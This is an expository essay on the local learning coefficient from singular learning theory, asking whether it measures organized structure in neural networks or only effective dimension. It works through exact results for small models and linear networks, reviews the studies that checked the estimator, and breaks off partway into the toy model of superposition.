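# Does the learning coefficient measure organized structure or only effective dimension?

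## What the learning coefficient is, and what a measure of structure would have to show

The learning coefficient, written λ, is a number that describes the shape of a statistical model's error surface around its best settings. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined it in 2001 as part of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that he founded. For two decades it interested mainly statisticians and a few algebraic geometers. In 2023 a group around Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, published a way to estimate it in trained neural networks, and researchers began to use it to follow what happens inside a network as it learns.

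Papers differ in how they describe the learning coefficient, λ. Some call it a corrected parameter count, meaning the number of weights a network effectively uses, which can be far below the number it has. Others treat it as a sign of the network's internal mechanisms that changes when a new one forms. But a network's effective parameter count may not reflect how organized it is. The network might have many tightly constrained weights and almost no organization, or an intricate mechanism that leaves most of its weights loosely constrained.

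### Loss, minima and volume

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A list of d weights is a point in a d-dimensional space, the parameter space, and training is a search through that space. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w predicts, averaged over all the data it could be given. With n training examples, we can compute only the average over those examples, written L_n(w). A minimum w* is a point such that no nearby point has lower loss.

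Training rarely lands exactly on a minimum, so it matters how much room there is close by. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from this. Draw a small ball around w*, choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and Watanabe found the law it obeys:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

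The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity; when m = 1, the logarithm drops out and only a power of ε is left. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more near-perfect weight settings remain at any small tolerance. This is usually called degeneracy, the freedom to change the weights with little or no change in the loss.

For example, if a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε wherever |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the condition becomes |w| < ε^(1/4), the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide.

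Both losses rise whenever the weight moves away from zero, so neither has a flat direction. The coefficient is lower for w⁴ because that loss rises more slowly near zero. λ is therefore not a count of flat directions or of the remaining directions.

The mathematician Liam Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, explains why counting the directions in which the loss curves upward at the minimum, and discarding the rest as unused, does not always give the effective dimension. (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the name for λ in algebraic geometry.) The count works if the loss is a sum of squares of some weights and does not depend on the others. It fails for w⁴, whose second derivative, 12w², is zero at w = 0. The count then gives zero effective dimensions, which could only be right if the weight made no difference anywhere. Carroll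 calls this kind of answer ridiculous and uses the volume exponent instead.

With several weights, λ depends on how the pieces of the loss combine. Suppose the loss is a sum f + g, where f and g depend on separate groups of weights. Any point with f < ε/2 and g < ε/2 has a total loss below ε, and any point with a total loss below ε has f < ε and g < ε. The volume therefore lies between two products of the separate volumes, so the exponents add. Carroll gives a different rule for products of powers. If each weight w_j enters with power 2k_j, then λ is the smallest of the values 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of weights that attain it. Watanabe's main technical step was to apply Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, to bring any reasonably smooth loss into this product form by a change of variables. It follows that λ is always rational.

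The table below shows eight small cases, each at the origin. Its last column gives the Hessian trace, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight.

| Loss | λ | m | Effective dimension 2λ | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
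| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Making a bowl a hundred times steeper multiplies the Hessian trace by a hundred but doesn't change λ, because steepness affects the constant factor in the volume law, not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove that λ also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, such as measuring the weights in different units. Such a change can alter the trace. For example, substituting w = 2u turns the bowl w² into 4u² and raises its second derivative from 2 to 8.

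The table also shows that different kinds of object can have the same learning coefficient. Five of its eight rows have λ = 1/2: a single weight, a much stiffer single weight, a weight paired with one that has no effect, two weights that are each half-constrained, and two weights where either can take any value as long as the other is zero. The multiplicity m distinguishes the last from the other four, but neither λ nor m distinguishes those four from one another. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) acknowledges that two models with different coefficients are different, but two models with the same coefficient may or may not be alike.

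A loss can have several minima, each with its own exponent. The loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ is zero at −1, where λ = 1/2, and at 1, where λ = 1/4. The global learning coefficient is the exponent in the volume law for the whole line, which is 1/4 because the minimum at 1 accounts for nearly all of the volume at small ε. A trained network sits at one particular parameter setting, so researchers measure the local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent in a neighborhood of that setting.

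### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly concerns regular models. In a regular model, different weights give different predictions, and any small change in the weights affects the predictions to first order. Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of change, is positive definite everywhere. Near a minimum, the loss is a quadratic bowl in all d directions, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

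In a regular model, the learning coefficient λ does not depend on what the model has learned. For example, a lookup table with k entries and one weight per entry outputs the weight for the entry it is given. Its squared-error loss is a sum of k squares, so λ = k/2 whether the entries are random numbers or the first k multiples of three. The coefficient can reflect the solution as well as the size of the model only if the model is not regular.

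A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. Murfet gave the standard example in a 2024 podcast interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's outputs. Such symmetries exist nearly everywhere in the parameter space and have little to do with what the network learned, so Murfet considers them boring and is interested instead in degeneracies that vary between solutions.

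Even in a network with two weights, changing the rule in the data can change the geometry of the minima while the architecture stays the same. Let the network multiply its input x by a and then by b, so that its output is abx, and scale the inputs so that x² averages 1. If the data follow the rule y = x, the loss is (ab − 1)². The minima form the curve ab = 1, and near each point on it one direction is constrained and one is free, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is a²b². The minima then form a cross made of the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and at its center λ is still 1/2 but m = 2. From the center, either weight can change without raising the loss, but not both at once, and no count of free directions describes that.

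For singular models, Watanabe's theory gives λ ≤ d/2, so the effective dimension 2λ is at most d, the number of weights. It can be a fraction, as in the w⁴ case.

Lau and colleagues also interpret the learning coefficient as the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an excess loss that is already small. Each bit specifying where the good weights lie in the ball can halve the remaining volume. When the tolerance falls from ε to ε/2, the volume of good weights shrinks by a factor of 2^λ (for small ε, where the logarithm hardly matters), so locating them takes λ more bits. For a regular model with 1,000 weights, that is 500 bits, or half a bit per weight, because halving a quadratic loss means narrowing each weight's range by a factor of √2.

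The learning coefficient is a rate, though it is easy to mistake for a total. A solution may take many bits to describe initially and few more to refine, or the reverse.

### What the coefficient does in Bayesian learning

The name "learning coefficient" comes from the role that λ plays in predicting how a Bayesian learner behaves. Such a learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It spreads belief over all of them and shifts that belief as data arrive. After n examples, the belief in a region of parameter space is proportional to exp(−F_n), where F_n is the region's free energy, so low free energy means high probability. For a region around a minimum w*,

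F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n + lower-order terms

The first term measures inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only with the logarithm of that amount. The multiplicity m enters through a smaller term, in log log n. For regular models λ = d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian Information Criterion, which statisticians have long used to compare models by their parameter counts.

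If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the first terms cancel, and the odds in favor of the one with the lower coefficient are n raised to the difference between the coefficients, apart from lower-order corrections. With coefficients of 10 and 11 and 10,000 examples, the odds are 10,000 to 1. If the coefficients are also equal, the formula gives the two solutions even odds at this order, no matter how differently they work.

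When two solutions differ in loss, which one the posterior favors depends on the number of examples, n. If one solution's λ is lower by 5 but its loss is higher by 0.01, the posterior favors this simpler solution until n × 0.01 exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 examples. It then shifts quickly to the more accurate and more complex solution. Singular learning theorists call this shift a phase transition, and it is the main reason researchers began looking for jumps in λ during training.

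The learning coefficient λ also governs generalization. Murfet told Filan that the Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds its lowest possible value by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a solution with λ = 50, the excess would be about 0.05 after 1,000 examples. In a regular model, half the parameter count would take the place of λ in this formula, which is good evidence for calling λ a dimension.

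None of these formulas describes ordinary training, in which an optimizer follows the slope of the loss from one random starting point. Murfet said in the interview that no theorem connects the formulas to this kind of training, and that researchers who apply the formulas' predictions to it are making a guess that experiments have to check. He added that the LLC is meaningful without that connection, because it reflects how disturbing the weights changes the loss.

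### How to estimate it

That last interpretation is the basis of the estimator. For all but a few models nobody can calculate λ with algebra, and nobody can measure a volume in a space of a million dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near w* and record how much worse they are on average:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

Here E[L_n(w)] is the average loss over the sampled settings, n is the number of data points, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler favors low loss. With a smaller β, it samples high-loss settings more often. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, which comes from Watanabe's theory.

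The formula returns λ because of the volume law. The sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss). If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss ε then has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. For example, with n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 8,686, and an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 87.

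The sampler must stay near w*, or the estimate will describe a different solution. The method therefore adds a penalty that pulls the weights toward w* like a spring. The localization strength γ is the spring's stiffness, so a larger γ keeps the samples closer to w*. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss for a small random batch of data, pulls them back toward w*, and adds random noise. The slope soon cancels the noise in directions where the loss rises steeply, but the weights drift in directions where it is nearly flat. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the method is usable on large networks, though its accuracy is established only where the true coefficient is known.

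### Two readings of one number

The effective-dimension reading stays closest to the theorems. According to Carroll, the central insight of Watanabe's theory is that λ is the correct measure of a singular model's effective dimensionality, because it appears wherever the formulas for a regular model have d/2. Hoogland and van Wingerden likewise say that λ acts as an effective dimension, up to a constant multiple. The description has also spread beyond the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), introduces the LLC as a measure of "effective local complexity" and explains it only in terms of how fast the low-loss volume shrinks. On this reading, a rise in λ means that the data now constrain more of the weights, and other methods are needed to find out what the weights do.

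The structural reading goes further. Its main advocates are Murfet and Timaeus, the research group that Hoogland and van Wingerden belong to. In the 2024 interview, Murfet argued roughly as follows. A pattern in the data is a constraint on the weights, and a constraint is an equation. Adding two equations (more or less) requires both constraints to hold, while multiplying them requires only one to hold. The loss of a network on real data is a very complicated constraint built from simpler ones, and the shape of its low-loss region is the shape of that constraint. A network that has learned only some of the patterns is in a region where only those patterns make the geometry complex. So λ, which measures how complex the geometry is, reflects how much the network has learned about its data.

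The sum and product rules partly support reading λ as a measure of how much has been learned. If two mechanisms use separate weights and contribute separately to the loss, their coefficients add, so a network that gains a mechanism should gain a definite amount of λ. But λ is only the total. A value of 10 could come from two mechanisms contributing 5 each, ten contributing 1 each, or twenty unrelated weights, each fixed by a different unrelated fact, with no mechanism at all. Showing that λ also measures what has been learned, or how it fits together, would require a further argument.

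Murfet warned against treating λ as the length of the shortest description of what the network does. He allowed that the two are close when the loss is locally a sum of squares, where λ is half the number of variables one has to specify. Elsewhere they differ, because λ also depends on how precisely each variable must be set. Instructions that still work when followed slightly inaccurately have an advantage over instructions that are short but fragile. Two networks could therefore contain equally elaborate mechanisms and differ in λ only because one tolerates more error.

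The structural reading's sense of "structure" is clearest in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, a paper by members of Timaeus with Murfet. They use the word loosely, borrowing a dictionary's phrase, for the "arrangement of and relation between parts or elements of something complex." They distinguish four places to look for it: the data, the geometry of the loss, the course of training, and the computation inside the finished network. They put the learning coefficient under geometry, and attention heads (components of a language model that move information from one word to another) and the circuits they form under computation. They hope that the four correspond, so that a change in one shows up in the others.

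This claim is more careful than "λ measures structure," and better. It means the link between coefficient and mechanism has to be discovered case by case, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't obvious in advance how the complexity of an attention head should relate to its function. They also note that structure requires a division of the whole into parts. A single number for a whole network doesn't distinguish its parts, which is presumably why they went on to compute refined LLCs, restricted to one component or one kind of data.

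Some researchers draw on both readings. Hoogland and van Wingerden use the language of dimension and want to find mechanisms with it. Watanabe also draws on both. In a sentence that Carroll quotes, he wrote that in singular models "the knowledge or grammar to be discovered corresponds to singularities in general." People who favor either reading accept the same theorems, but they disagree about how much one can infer about a network's internal structure from a change in λ.

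### What would count as measuring structure

If structure is an arrangement of parts, a measure of it should depend on how many parts there are, what each one does and how they connect. Researchers can test for each dependence separately in networks whose mechanisms are known from independent evidence.

Count is the easiest test to pass. The test is whether λ rises by a steady amount per copy across networks that contain one, two, three or more copies of the same sort of mechanism. By the sum rule it should, provided that the copies don't share weights. But a success doesn't favor the structural reading, because the effective-dimension reading predicts it as well. If each copy constrains twenty weights, then each adds 10 to λ, and a plain tally of constrained weights would also rise steadily. A failure would be more informative, because it would mean that the copies interact or that some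 of them are far more tightly constrained than others.

Testing whether the learning coefficient distinguishes kinds of structure requires two networks that solve the same task equally well by different methods. The coefficient should be similar for networks that use the same method and different for networks that don't, even when network width or training length changes. Otherwise, we couldn't tell from λ alone which method a network uses. A difference between two networks' coefficients isn't enough, because it could have another cause, such as one method using more weights.

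To test whether λ tracks arrangement, the parts have to stay the same while their connections change. For example, the same features might take on a different geometry, or two components that worked independently might come to feed one into the other. The two readings differ most in this case. If rewiring leaves the number and tightness of the constraints unchanged, then λ should not change at all under the effective-dimension reading, whereas a measure of structure should change.

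The last test concerns content that has no organization. It relies on a distinction the mathematician Warren Weaver drew in *Science and Complexity* (1948), which depends on how a problem's variables relate to one another rather than how many there are. Millions of balls colliding on a huge billiard table are a problem of disorganized complexity, because each variable is erratic but averages describe the whole well. A living cell also has many variables, but they depend on one another in ways that averages don't capture, so Weaver called this kind of problem one of organized complexity.

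A neural network that has memorized a random table stores many entries that have no bearing on each other. Every entry has to be right, so each constrains some weights, and on the effective-dimension reading λ ought to be high. A measure of organization ought to be low for this network and higher for one that produces its answers by a rule with several interlocking steps. The lookup model with one weight per entry doesn't show this difference. With 100 entries, its coefficient is 50 whether the entries are random numbers or multiples of three. A neural network's coefficient could in principle distinguish the two cases, since the network can learn the rule instead of storing the table. But the coefficient might then fall as the organization appears, while a measure of structure ought to rise.

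## Small models in which the coefficient can be calculated

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for a few small models. Whoever writes down the loss of such a model also chooses its mechanisms and how they depend on one another, so we know what structure λ should reflect.

### Two mechanisms, both needed or interchangeable

One small model is a network with two mechanisms, each with ten weights of its own. The vector x lists the errors in the first mechanism's weights, so x = 0 means those weights are exactly right, and y lists the errors in the second mechanism's weights. The sum of squared errors is |x|² for the first mechanism and |y|² for the second.

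Suppose the task requires both mechanisms. An error in either adds to the loss, which is |x|² + |y|². This is a squared distance in twenty dimensions, so the settings with loss below ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to (√ε)^20 = ε^10. The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε, so λ = 10. Each mechanism alone has ten dimensions, so by the same argument its coefficient is 5, and the two coefficients add.

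The sum rule from the previous section also holds for losses of other shapes, provided that they depend on separate weights. The rule comes from multiplying the separate volumes. This multiplies their powers of the logarithm too, so the values of m − 1 also add.

Now suppose that either mechanism is enough. An idealized loss for this case is the product |x|²|y|², which is zero when either factor is zero. If we pick x and y at random from ten-dimensional balls of radius 1, the chance that |x|² is below t is t^5. The chance that a = −log|x|² exceeds T is therefore e^(−5T), so a is distributed like the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at a constant rate of 5 per unit of time. The number b = −log|y|² is distributed like the lifetime of a second such bulb.

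The loss is below ε exactly when a + b exceeds T = log(1/ε), or in other words when a bulb and its one replacement together last beyond time T. Either the first bulb survives that long, with probability e^(−5T), or exactly one failure occurs before T, with probability 5T e^(−5T). Adding these and putting ε back gives

V(ε) ∝ ε^5 (1 + 5 log(1/ε))

so λ = 5 and m = 2. With k interchangeable copies there are k − 1 replacements and the highest power of the logarithm is k − 1. So λ stays at 5 and m = k. If all k copies are necessary, λ = 5k and m = 1.

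When the mechanisms differ in size, the smaller one determines the coefficient. If one has ten weights and the other has six, their bulbs fail at rates 5 and 3, and an unusually long total lifetime is nearly always due to the bulb with the lower rate. Then λ = 3 and m = 1, and the ten-weight mechanism can't be detected from either number. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves both rules, with their multiplicities, for losses made from sums of squares of analytic functions.

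In practice, the multiplicity would be a poor way to count spare copies, because the standard estimate barely changes with it. With 100,000 data points and the usual temperature, a perfect sampler would return about 4.87 for two interchangeable mechanisms and 5 for one, and sampling noise could easily hide that difference. The product loss is also an idealization. Redundant parts of real networks, such as the several Fourier circuits a network may learn for modular addition, often add their outputs, and then the minimum rule may not hold.

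### Can one number encode an arrangement?

As the previous section mentioned, λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. A division into layers or attention heads may not, because it groups individual weights and a change of coordinates can mix weights from different groups. In the example, we can replace x and y with u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. Every entry of u and v then mixes the two mechanisms equally, but λ and m do not change.

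The λ of a whole network does not encode how its components are arranged, if "encode" means that the arrangement could be worked out from λ alone. Two networks whose losses differ only by a change of coordinates have the same λ, however differently their weights divide into components.

λ can depend on how mechanisms are arranged, although its value doesn't identify the arrangement. The sum and the product use the same twenty weights and the same two mechanisms, but λ is 10 for the sum and 5 for the product. The models differ in whether both mechanisms are necessary or the two are interchangeable. That relation between the mechanisms stays the same under every smooth change of coordinates.

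Refined LLCs, which are calculated by varying only one component's weights, reintroduce a dependence on the coordinates. The table gives the refined LLCs for the first mechanism, with the second held fixed.

| Situation | λ | m | Refined LLC of the first mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, both in place | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Either suffices, only the first in place | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Either suffices, both in place | 5 | 2 | 0 |

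The value in the last row is zero because, when y = 0, the loss is zero for every x. So when a network acquires a backup, λ for the whole network stays the same, but the refined LLC of the original mechanism falls from 5 to 0. Disabling the original mechanism would also have no effect on performance. The refined LLC also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the mixed coordinates, if u varies while v stays at zero, the loss is |u|⁴/4 and the refined LLC is 2.5. A refined LLC can therefore provide information about a component, but someone has to choose the component beforehand.

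### Linear networks

Deep linear networks are the richest family of models for which the learning coefficient can be calculated exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Its loss surface is still complicated, because many different sequences of matrices have the same product.

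Miki Aoyagi published a formula for λ in these networks in 2024. As Lau and colleagues restate it, λ depends on the widths of the layers and on the rank r of the map that the network has to learn, which is the number of independent input directions that affect the output. Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) explain in *Geometry of Fibers of the Multiplication Map of Deep Linear Neural Networks* that the formula requires the target to be a linear map that the network can represent. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers networks that also have thresholds, which are constants added at each layer.

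If all layers have the same width d and there are N matrices, the formula reduces to

λ ≈ r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N)

apart from a rounding term of at most N/16. A d × d matrix of rank r takes r(2d − r) independent numbers to specify, and the first term is half of that. The second term comes from directions that the map doesn't use, which the network must still hold at zero. For width 10 the exact values are as follows.

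| Matrices | Weights | λ at rank 0 | λ at rank 5 | λ at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 50 |

Quadrupling the number of weights never raises λ and often lowers it, so λ is a better measure of complexity than the weight count. In networks with more than one matrix, λ also rises with the rank of what the network has learned, but unevenly. In the two-matrix network, the first five directions add 9.5 to λ and the next five add 3, because each new direction also leaves one fewer unused direction that must stay at zero. Dividing λ by a fixed amount therefore doesn't give the number of directions learned.

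In this family, λ depends on the map only through its rank. A map that copies five of its ten inputs and discards the rest has the same λ as a random map of rank 5.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can differ between internal arrangements of a network that produce identical outputs. Suppose a network multiplies two 10 × 10 matrices and maps every input to zero. If both matrices are zero, the LLC is 37.5. If the first is zero and the second is invertible, any change to the first changes the output, so the data constrain all 100 of its entries and the LLC is 50. But the LLC differs here exactly because the data constrain the weights more tightly in the second case, so the example doesn't decide between the structural reading and the effective-dimension reading.

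### Needed units, spare units and symmetries

There are fewer exact results for networks with nonlinear units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for networks with N inputs, one hidden layer and M outputs. Some hidden units are necessary to reproduce the target and the rest are spare. When all the weights of the spare units are zero, each necessary unit contributes (M + N)/2 to the bound, which is half the number of its weights. This holds for smooth, non-polynomial activation functions, provided the units' effects on the output are linearly independent. Discrete inputs, which several of the best-understood small networks have, require separate treatment.

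Each spare unit adds much less to the bound than a necessary unit does. Kurumadani compares calculating the spare units' contribution to 2λ to counting the items bought on a shopping trip. The budget is the number of input weights in the spare units, and their output weights limit how many items can be bought. The prices are the powers in the activation function's Taylor series, and the cheapest items are bought first. For tanh, these are the odd powers, and with one input and one output there is one item at each price. Nine spare units give a budget of 9, which buys the items priced 1, 3 and 5. This adds 3 to 2λ, or 1.5 to λ. One necessary unit, with two weights, adds 1 to λ.

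For networks with one input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with exact values that Aoyagi found earlier. With more inputs, the bound can be higher than the true coefficient. For example, with two square matrices of width d and a target of zero, the bound is d²/2, while the true coefficient is about 3d²/8.

The position of the spare units also matters. A spare unit can have all its weights at zero, or it can copy the input weights of a necessary unit and keep its output weight at zero, and the network computes the same function either way. For tanh with one input and one output, copying gives the lower of the two bounds when there are at most nine spare units, and zeroing gives the lower one when there are more. Here λ reflects the Taylor series of the activation function and the number of weights on each side of a unit. It tracks the number of necessary units well, but a unit that detects something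 meaningful contributes as much to it as one that doesn't.

*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) reports a case in which λ does not reflect singularities that one would expect it to reflect. The networks are polynomial, meaning that each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power. The functions that such a network can compute form a curved surface in the space of functions, and this surface may cross itself or come to a sharp point. Singular learning theory ties low coefficients to singularities, so one would expect λ to drop at these singularities even when no unit is idle or redundant.

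Let d be the number of weights minus the number of independent symmetries, which are continuous changes to the weights, such as rescalings, that never alter the function. Graziani proves that if, at every real weight setting that produces the function, small weight changes can move the function in all d remaining directions, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, as at an ordinary point of the surface. Self-crossings can meet this condition, so λ can be the same there as at an ordinary point. At a cusp, however, small changes near some weight setting move the function in only r < d directions to first order, and λ is at most (d + r)/4. For d = 8 and r = 6, λ is at most 3.5, compared with 4 at an ordinary point.

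The reason is that λ is calculated from the neighborhood of one weight setting at a time. A self-crossing occurs where separate regions of weight space produce the same function, and no single neighborhood contains more than one of those regions. In one of Graziani's examples, with d = 8, three families of weight settings produce the same function. No symmetry connects the families, and λ is 4 in all three. Whether they are three different mechanisms is debatable, but if they are, λ does not distinguish between them.

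λ can also drop at a function where the space of functions has no singularity. Graziani considers a network with a single input x, weights a and b, and output ba²x². The functions it can compute form a straight line, which has no singularities, but λ is 1/2 at every function on the line except zero, where it is 1/4. A drop in λ is therefore evidence about the map from weights to functions, and need not mean that the function itself is special.

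### How far to trust the estimates

Networks of practical interest have no formula for the learning coefficient, so it has to be estimated. The estimator can be checked on linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, did this soon after the method appeared, when the only evidence of its accuracy came from models with two weights. They generated linear networks of random depth, width and rank, with up to 100 million weights. The estimates agreed closely with the formula across all sizes, even when the researchers first had to find a minimum by ordinary training.

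They also checked the sampler against a slower method that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a small ReLU network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two methods gave almost the same results. In another test they rescaled neighboring layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which leaves the function unchanged. The estimate stayed the same, but only because they used their knowledge of the rescaling to adjust the sampler's step for each layer by hand.

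Furman and Lau pointed out a weakness in their comparison with Aoyagi's formula. The formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect weight settings, but they measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one. They expected the two values to be close but weren't certain. The two can differ by a third, as they do for the zero map. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter benchmark, using Lehalleur and Rimányi's analysis to generate weight settings whose own LLC they could compute exactly. Some settings were "special", with the lowest possible LLC, and others were "generic" and less degenerate. The generic ones were feasible only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because computing their exact LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems.

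Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, including the plain SGLD used in most earlier work. Each gave the right answer on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did, a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. A variant called RMSPropSGLD, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradient, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly by coefficient. Correct ranking matters because most applications compare coefficients and don't need their absolute values.

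More worryingly, the errors depend on degeneracy itself. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic settings and consistently too low at special ones, while RMSPropSGLD's were too high at generic settings. If two networks differ in degeneracy, the sampler's bias differs between them too, and may account for part of the measured gap in λ. This is a minor concern when the gap is large, but the bias could account for all of a gap of a few percent.

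The usual proofs that SGLD samples correctly don't apply to linear networks with two or more matrices. The proofs assume that the slope of the loss grows at most in proportion to distance. In a linear network with N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even with two matrices the slope grows like the cube of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that the full-data version of SGLD diverges under such conditions. They regard SGLD's success near a single minimum as an unexplained empirical fact.

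In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) estimated the learning coefficient λ for trained networks made of two matrices, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of width r. The theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates included the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², so it had the right shape, but both terms were about 13 or 14 percent too small in magnitude. The number of weights rose with r, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimates depended on what the networks had learned or on their capacity.

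The same problem affects a result for autoencoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Lakkapragada's estimates rose almost linearly with the dimension of the data (R² = 0.998), but the narrow layer also widened with the data, adding 256 connection weights per dimension. No exact value is available for these networks, so the linear fit doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

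The estimates departed from theory in the simplest models, polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 fitted to 500 points. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be half the number of its coefficients. The estimates were lower than that, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs creates singularities, because different polynomials can agree on an interval. This can't be right, since two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are the same polynomial.

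A better explanation is that the estimator has limited resolution. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x^20 by 1 raises the mean squared error by only about 2 × 10^(−14). In principle the data constrain that coefficient, and the exact λ counts it in full. But the penalty that keeps the samples near their starting point is far stronger than this effect on the error, so the samples vary as if the data didn't constrain the coefficient at all. Above degree 500, there are also too few data points to determine every coefficient. An estimate therefore describes the volume at the tolerance and sample size used, whereas the theoretical λ describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero and the amount of data goes to infinity.

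Another difficulty is that the point under study may not be a minimum. The estimator subtracts the loss at the starting point from the average loss nearby. If training hasn't finished, the sampler can drift to settings with lower loss than the starting point, which lowers the estimate. With 100,000 examples and the usual temperature, a drop of 0.001 in the average loss lowers the estimate by about 8.7, and the estimate can even become negative. This problem can affect measurements of λ during training. Furman and Lau tracked λ in a linear network that learned directions one after another, pausing near a saddle point (a flat place that is not a minimum) each time. Their estimate, from a modified version of the method, rose with the rank, and the training loss showed the same steps.

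Outside these solvable families, the true coefficient is usually unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Furman and Lau concluded that it would be impossible to tell whether the estimates are accurate for nonlinear networks until mathematicians derived exact coefficients for more models. When Hitchcock and Hoogland studied attention heads in a small language model, they could check only whether repeated estimates were stable and consistent. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training and failed obviously when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD sometimes gave a plausible but wrong estimate with no obvious sign of failure.

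## A toy model of superposition: adding features and rearranging them

Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022. It is a nonlinear network small enough that its internal arrangement can be drawn. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the learning coefficient λ for several of the model's solutions and studies how the network moves between them.

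The input is a list of six numbers, called features. In each example one feature, picked at random, takes a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network squeezes the six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct all six. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases, one for each output. Each column of W is a pair of numbers, so we can draw it as an arrow in the plane. When feature i has the value x, output j is ReLU(x W_i·W_j + b_j), where W_i·W_j is the dot product of the two arrows. Output i should then equal x, and every other output should be zero. The loss is the average squared error, added up over the six outputs.

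Two arrows that are at least 90° apart don't interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative and the ReLU outputs zero. If they are closer, each feature also triggers the other's output. A negative bias can cancel a weak false response, but it lowers the correct response too. At most four arrows fit in a plane without interference, so the network can either reconstruct four features perfectly and ignore two, or represent more features with some error on each.

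### Three solutions and their dimension counts

Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning points where its slope is zero in every direction. In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and their biases are −0.28. The sixth feature has no arrow, and the network always outputs zero for it. In the 6-gon, six arrows of length 1.32 point to the corners of a regular hexagon, and their biases are −0.62.

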